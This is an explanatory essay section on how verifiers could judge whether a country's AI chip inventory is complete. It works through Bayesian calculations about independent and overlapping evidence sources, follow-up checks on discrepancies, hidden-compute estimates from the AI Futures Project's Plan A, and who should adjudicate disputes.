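Suppose a verifier starts with a 20% probability (the prior) that a country has one undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100e. If the cluster exists, sales records have a 50% chance of revealing it, satellite images 40% and informants 30%. None of these sources ever gives a false alarm. The verifier checks all three and finds no sign of a cluster.

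Among 1,000 countries in the same position, 200 would have a hidden cluster and 800 would not. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three miss a hidden cluster is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.21, so they would miss 42 of the 200. The verifier would find nothing in those 42 countries or in the 800 without a hidden cluster. When it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden cluster therefore falls to 42 out of 842, or about 5%.

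Odds make the calculation shorter:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the finding is if the inventory is complete than if it is not. The probability of finding nothing is 1 if there is no hidden cluster and 0.21 if there is one, so the ratio is 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Multiplying by this ratio raises the odds against a hidden cluster from 4:1 to about 19:1.

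Now suppose the analysts looked only at images of addresses from the sales records, and every informant worked for one of the sellers. The images and informants could then reveal only clusters that the sales records would also reveal. All three sources would miss 100 of the 200 clusters, and the probability of a hidden cluster would be 100 out of 900, or about 11%. A verifier that requires 90% confidence could accept the claim if the sources were independent but not if they overlapped like this, even though it found nothing in either case.

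Sources can also complement each other. If the analysts used the images only to look for clusters whose chips never appear in sales records, the 50% and the 40% of hidden clusters that the two sources detect would not overlap. Those two sources alone would miss just 10% of hidden clusters and reduce the probability to 2.4%, which is better than all three independent sources. A verifier who can add one more source should therefore look for one that detects clusters the others miss, even if its detection probability is fairly low.

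Detection probabilities also depend on the size of the stock. The table uses invented detection probabilities, starts from a 20% prior for each size, and assumes the sources are independent.

| Hidden stock | Detection by sales records, images and informants | Chance that all three miss it | Probability that it exists after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 10%, 0%, 5% | 86% | 18% |
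| 10,000 H100e | 50%, 40%, 30% | 21% | 5% |
| 100,000 H100e | 90%, 80%, 60% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

A search that finds nothing almost rules out the largest hidden stock but barely changes the probability of the smallest. A report of finding nothing is therefore useful only if the verifier also states what size of stock the search makes unlikely.

False alarms make an empty search slightly less informative. If sales records would wrongly point to a hidden cluster in 10% of honest countries, finding nothing in them has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, instead of 2. A source that nobody has checked has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

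For AI chips, most detection probabilities are still guesses. If the true probabilities for the 10,000 H100e cluster were 30%, 20% and 10%, three independent sources finding nothing would still leave an 11% chance that it exists. Overestimating each probability by 20 percentage points would therefore distort the result as much as treating overlapping sources as independent.

Governments will probably also disagree about the prior probability that the inventory is incomplete. After the same search with the original detection probabilities, a friendly government that started at 5% would end at about 1%, while a rival that started at 50% would end at 17%. They could accept every finding and still disagree about whether the inventory meets a standard of 90% confidence. They may find it easier to agree on the likelihood ratio, because it doesn't depend on the prior. The rival would need a ratio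 of 9 to reach 90% confidence, almost twice the ratio these three sources provide.

### How sources can agree and be wrong

Two accurate sources will usually agree because they describe the same chips, but sources can also agree because they contain the same errors. To test for shared errors, a verifier should check whether the images are more likely to miss a hidden cluster when the sales records have missed it.

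Two sources can agree because someone copied one into the other. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He later admitted making the story up. Anyone who counted the reports as independent would have thought the evidence was much stronger than it was.

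Two sources may also get their data from the same provider. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing its own estimates of chip sales among the buyers. If its sales figure for one type of chip were 10% too low, its estimates of the owners' holdings of that chip would also add up to a total 10% too low.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice because sources can share them even when their data are separate. Suppose one analyst estimates a site's chips from its power bill and another from its cooling fans, and both assume that the chips are H100s. If the chips are B200s, which use more power, both analysts will overestimate the number of chips by about 43%.

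Sources can also all miss the same chips. Sales ledgers, customs filings and cloud bills cover chips that someone sold, shipped across a border or rented. None of them would include chips that a state factory delivered directly to that state's army.

Finally, a government may control several of the records and remove the same 5,000 chips from all of them.

Besides tracing where each figure came from, a verifier can look at the errors. If clerks mistype about 1% of serial numbers, a registry of 10,000 chips should have around 100 mismatches with the manufacturer's ledger. If there are none, someone probably copied the registry from the ledger or corrected it against the ledger. The manufacturer could also add a few invented serial numbers to the ledger and tell only the verifier. If those numbers turned up in the registry, the verifier would know that its keeper had copied them.

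### Are the six verification layers independent?

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an AI agreement through six "largely independent" layers, each of which could be sufficient alone if fully implemented. The claim covers how owners use their chips as well as whether they have hidden any. The table shows what each layer depends on, based mostly on the weaknesses that Baker and colleagues list.

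| Layer | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips log traces of their activity | Chip suppliers that the verifier can trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared use | Devices that both sides have vetted, and trusted computers for the analysis |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for it | Sensors that nobody has tampered with, and trusted computers for the analysis |
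| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Whether those people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Methods that other countries can't easily check |

The claim is convincing when it compares technical layers with those that rely on people, because defeating one kind doesn't defeat the other. Someone who extracts a chip's private key still has to keep engineers from talking, and frightening them into silence won't change a power reading.

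It is weaker within each group. Network taps and analogue sensors may both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a state that corrupted those computers might defeat both. Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence sources all depend on roughly the same staff.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 60% chance that a government has frightened its staff into silence. In that case, each of the three personnel layers has a 5% chance of revealing a hidden cluster. Otherwise, each has a 60% chance. On average, each layer has a 27% chance. If the layers were independent, the chance that all three missed the cluster would be 0.73³, or 39%. Because the same intimidation affects all three, the actual chance is 0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.4³, or 54%.

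In a completeness test, the three technical layers would probably also all depend on production and sales records. A network tap or power sensor measures only the chips it is attached to, and an owner could leave a hidden cluster without one. The verifier would therefore need the records to check that every chip had a tap, a sensor or the right built-in features. If all three layers relied on the same records, a chip missing from those records could escape all three.

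The six layers therefore look more like three sources of evidence about hidden chips: supply-chain records, people who know about the chips, and technical intelligence such as intercepted messages. Satellite images could be a fourth, although Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement.

Nobody can measure the dependence yet, because many of the technologies do not exist or have not faced a determined attack. Baker and colleagues say that owners could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They recommend red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it. If the same team attacked several layers, the results would show how often a trick that defeated one layer also defeated another.

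### What each kind of disagreement suggests

A disagreement between sources often shows a verifier where to look next. The table covers four common patterns.

| Pattern | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped but not registered | Chips in transit or storage, a late or mistyped entry, or a cluster below the reporting threshold | An undeclared cluster, or diversion through a shell company | Trace a random sample of serial numbers to the last known holder, and visit that address |
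| Registered but not found | Chips under repair, recently moved or scrapped, or a duplicate entry | Secret resale, or false entries that make the totals agree | Get the repair slip or new address, and test the chips there |
| A powered site with no registered chips | An ordinary data centre, a cryptocurrency mine, a factory, or a building still under construction | An undeclared cluster | Visit at short notice, and look inside the racks and storerooms |
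| Chips with no shipment record | Old or second-hand chips, a missing reseller file, or a shipment under a general customs code | Smuggling, a secret factory, or false serial numbers | Ask the manufacturer when it made each chip and who bought it |

The best next check is the one whose result would differ most between the innocent and suspicious explanations. Suppose 2,000 chips are missing from the registry and their owner says they are in a warehouse. A signed statement from the owner would be nearly useless, since an honest owner and a smuggler would both sign it. A visit would be much more useful. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of confirming the chips if the owner is honest and a 5% chance of being fooled by dummies if it is not. Finding what look like 2,000 chips would then be 19 times as likely with an honest owner as with a dishonest one. In the Megaspeed case, a published warehouse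 count would have been much stronger evidence than Nvidia's assurance.

The verifier can also tell the explanations apart with little effort by waiting. If 1,700 of the 2,000 chips appear in the registry within two months, late paperwork probably explains most of the gap. The verifier can then concentrate on the other 300, although it should check that the new entries describe real chips.

American rules should help a verifier trace shipped chips. According to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, the rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and official guidance lists warning signs for resellers and distributors. But C4ADS finds that gaps in enforcement remain. If a chip's trail ends at a reseller, the verifier will have to look for the chip itself.

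Two discrepancies may have the same cause. Suppose country A can't find 1,900 registered H200s, and inspectors in country B find 1,850 H200s with no shipment record. If each country investigated alone, A might conclude that its owners had scrapped the chips without reporting it, while B might accept that its owners had bought old stock. Comparing serial numbers could show that 1,850 chips had moved from A to B, leaving 50 to explain. Verifiers should therefore compare unresolved cases before closing any.

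### Why a flag should start an inquiry

As with the program that searches satellite images, a fairly accurate test can flag many more honest owners than dishonest ones if most owners are honest. Suppose a country has 2,000 owners of AI clusters, and 20 of them are hiding chips. Comparing customs records with the registry flags 80% of the owners who are hiding chips and 5% of the honest ones. That is 16 owners who are hiding chips and 99 who are honest, so a flagged owner has a 14% chance of hiding chips.

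A flagged owner is still 14 times as likely to be hiding chips as an owner picked at random, whose chance is 1%. That is a good reason to ask for documents or visit a warehouse, but a poor reason to impose sanctions.

Suppose inspectors then visit all 115 flagged owners. The visits confirm the suspicion for 90% of the guilty owners and wrongly do so for 10% of the innocent ones. About 24 owners remain under suspicion, and 14 of them (59%) are guilty. Another independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 14 owners, 93% of them guilty.

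This works only if the checks are independent. If the second check used the same customs records, which counted some shipments twice, it could flag the same 99 innocent owners again, and the second finding would add no evidence against them.

Each check also clears some guilty owners, and by the end only about 13 of the original 20 remain under suspicion. To find more of them, a verifier could keep a file on owners who failed only one check and look again if new evidence appeared.

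### Percentages and absolute amounts

Even after a verifier has followed up every flag, some computing capacity may remain unaccounted for. A small percentage can be a large amount, as Plan A illustrates. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan, a July 2026 proposal from the non-profit AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

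Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but speaks only for himself, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and tracing customer records, then move almost all of them to sites where each country could send auditors.

A supplement to the plan estimates how much computing capacity China could hide. According to a passage quoted in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

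If the world had 22 million H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's ownership figures imply for the end of 2025, 0.1% would be 22,000 H100e and 1.4% would be 308,000. The example claim at the start of this subject, about a single country, had a tolerance of 5,000 H100e, or about 0.02% of that world stock. A verifier could therefore locate 99.9% of the world stock and still miss more than four times that tolerance.

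A fixed percentage also represents more computing capacity as the world's stock grows. The same discussion gives the median estimate of hidden capacity as 1.5 million H100e, which is 1.4% or less of the total only if the world has at least 107 million H100e when the deal begins. That estimate is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China through 2025.

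Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, also give a high percentage, saying that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that owners could declare. This makes verification more practical, but owners might not declare all of those data centres, and the other 1% isn't necessarily hidden. If the total is 22 million H100e, that 1% would be 220,000 H100e, which would matter much more if one government held it than if it were spread among thousands of small companies.

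Whether the percentage or the absolute amount matters more depends on the danger. If the fear is that a secret project could overtake the legal ones, its share of the world's computing capacity is a reasonable measure. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if a fixed amount of computing capacity is enough to build something dangerous, even a small share of a very large total could be too much.

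A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* makes the second argument. He assumes that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, and estimates the capacity of 1.5 million H100e at 1.5 million to 6 million times that. He worries that a secret project could use this capacity to simulate human thought at high speed. One reply is that the 1.5 million H100e figure doesn't allow for the chance that someone detects the project, and that the plan is already meant to limit this danger. Algorithms can spread to a covert project but computing capacity can't, so the plan heavily restricts progress in algorithms while letting legal computing capacity grow.

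This reply addresses the fear that a covert project will overtake legal ones better than the fear that it will reach some fixed threshold of capability. More legal computing capacity makes a covert project smaller by comparison, but it doesn't reduce what that project can do. The plan's restrictions on algorithms would have to do that, and some critics doubt they are strong enough. In the AI Futures Project's announcement thread, one commenter argues that researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. He would restrict the spread of research itself. Another participant calls his criticism overstated because Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress.

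More efficient algorithms would also change what counts as a complete inventory. If the same training run needed half as much computing capacity next year, 5,000 hidden H100e would be as useful as 10,000 are now. The tolerance would have to fall to 2,500 H100e to give the same protection. Alexander accepts that once someone can train a dangerous AI on hardware that a university might own, "trustless deals become impossible", because anyone could hide a few supercomputers.

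*Additional research for Plan A* says that many members of the team had different intuitions about how much a covert project could hide, and that substantial uncertainty remains. The range of 0.1% to 1.4% is therefore better as a guide to what a verifier should prepare for than as a measure of what the verifier would miss.

### Who sees the evidence and who decides

Someone has to decide whether 2,000 missing chips are a clerical error or part of a secret cluster. Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, each country would regulate its own companies and all of them could verify what the others were doing, rather than leaving that decision to a single global regulator.

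This avoids having to find a judge that both sides trust, and lets each government use its secret intelligence. But the United States and China could study the same anomaly and reach opposite conclusions, with nobody to settle the dispute. As in the earlier example, they might agree on the evidence and disagree only because they had different priors.

Secret intelligence makes such disputes harder to resolve. An agency may know about a cluster from an intercepted call, but revealing the call would warn the other side to change its phones.

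A third country should treat an accusation presented without evidence as a weak signal. Suppose a government would accuse its rival in 60% of cases where the rival had a hidden cluster, and in 20% of cases where it did not, by mistake or for political advantage. A third country that initially put the chance of a hidden cluster at 20% should raise it to 43% after an accusation. The accuser might have good reasons to be almost certain, but the third country can't see them.

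One solution is to use secret intelligence to choose where to look, and then rely on what inspectors find there. The accusing government would name a building, and inspectors would collect serial numbers that anyone could check with the manufacturer. But naming the building may still reveal an informant if only a few people knew about the building. Governments can sometimes share the intelligence itself, as in 1993, when the United States let the IAEA's board see satellite images of the suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea.

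The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends preparing for both national and shared verification. Besides the intelligence monitoring described earlier, it wants the United States to coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification technology. With such a data centre, rival governments could all examine the same evidence about declared chips.

An international body could judge anomalies instead. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows why this might be worthwhile. In 2002 and 2003 the American government said Iraq had bought the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The IAEA examined the evidence and concluded in March 2003 that the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq had said. Investigations after the invasion supported the IAEA. But its finding did not stop the war, so a correct judgment by an independent body can fail to make a powerful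 government wait.

Two governments that judge each other might also have reasons to overlook violations. Both might be hiding chips, or might fear that a public accusation would end a deal they wanted to keep. A commenter in the announcement thread notes that the American and Chinese governments could probably build larger covert projects than outsiders. He was criticising a proposal to restrict advanced AI research to people cleared by the two governments, but his point also applies to chips, because the parties with the best access to the evidence would also be the most able to cheat.

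Other countries could reduce that risk if they could see the records and request checks. In Alexander's account, they would join Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and receive shared benefits in return for following the rules. A stronger role would make it harder for the two main powers to settle an anomaly quietly, but it would also give more people access to commercial and military secrets.

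A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and thinks the United States might take over its AI companies. If that happened, verification would lose some of its independent sources, because the government would control the cloud providers' and large buyers' records that are supposed to test its own inventory.

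Some people object to any tracking of chips because they fear a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips, such as the H100 at about $40,000 each, and not phones or laptops. This is a good answer for most private individuals but less reassuring to a small company with a few servers, since inspectors who followed up every anomaly might ask about its customers and purchases.

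Whoever judges anomalies, the parties could agree before the first dispute which discrepancies require a response, how long the owner has to explain them, which check comes next, and what follows if the owner refuses it. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that others could presume it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A judge could then act on a refusal without first proving that undeclared chips exist.
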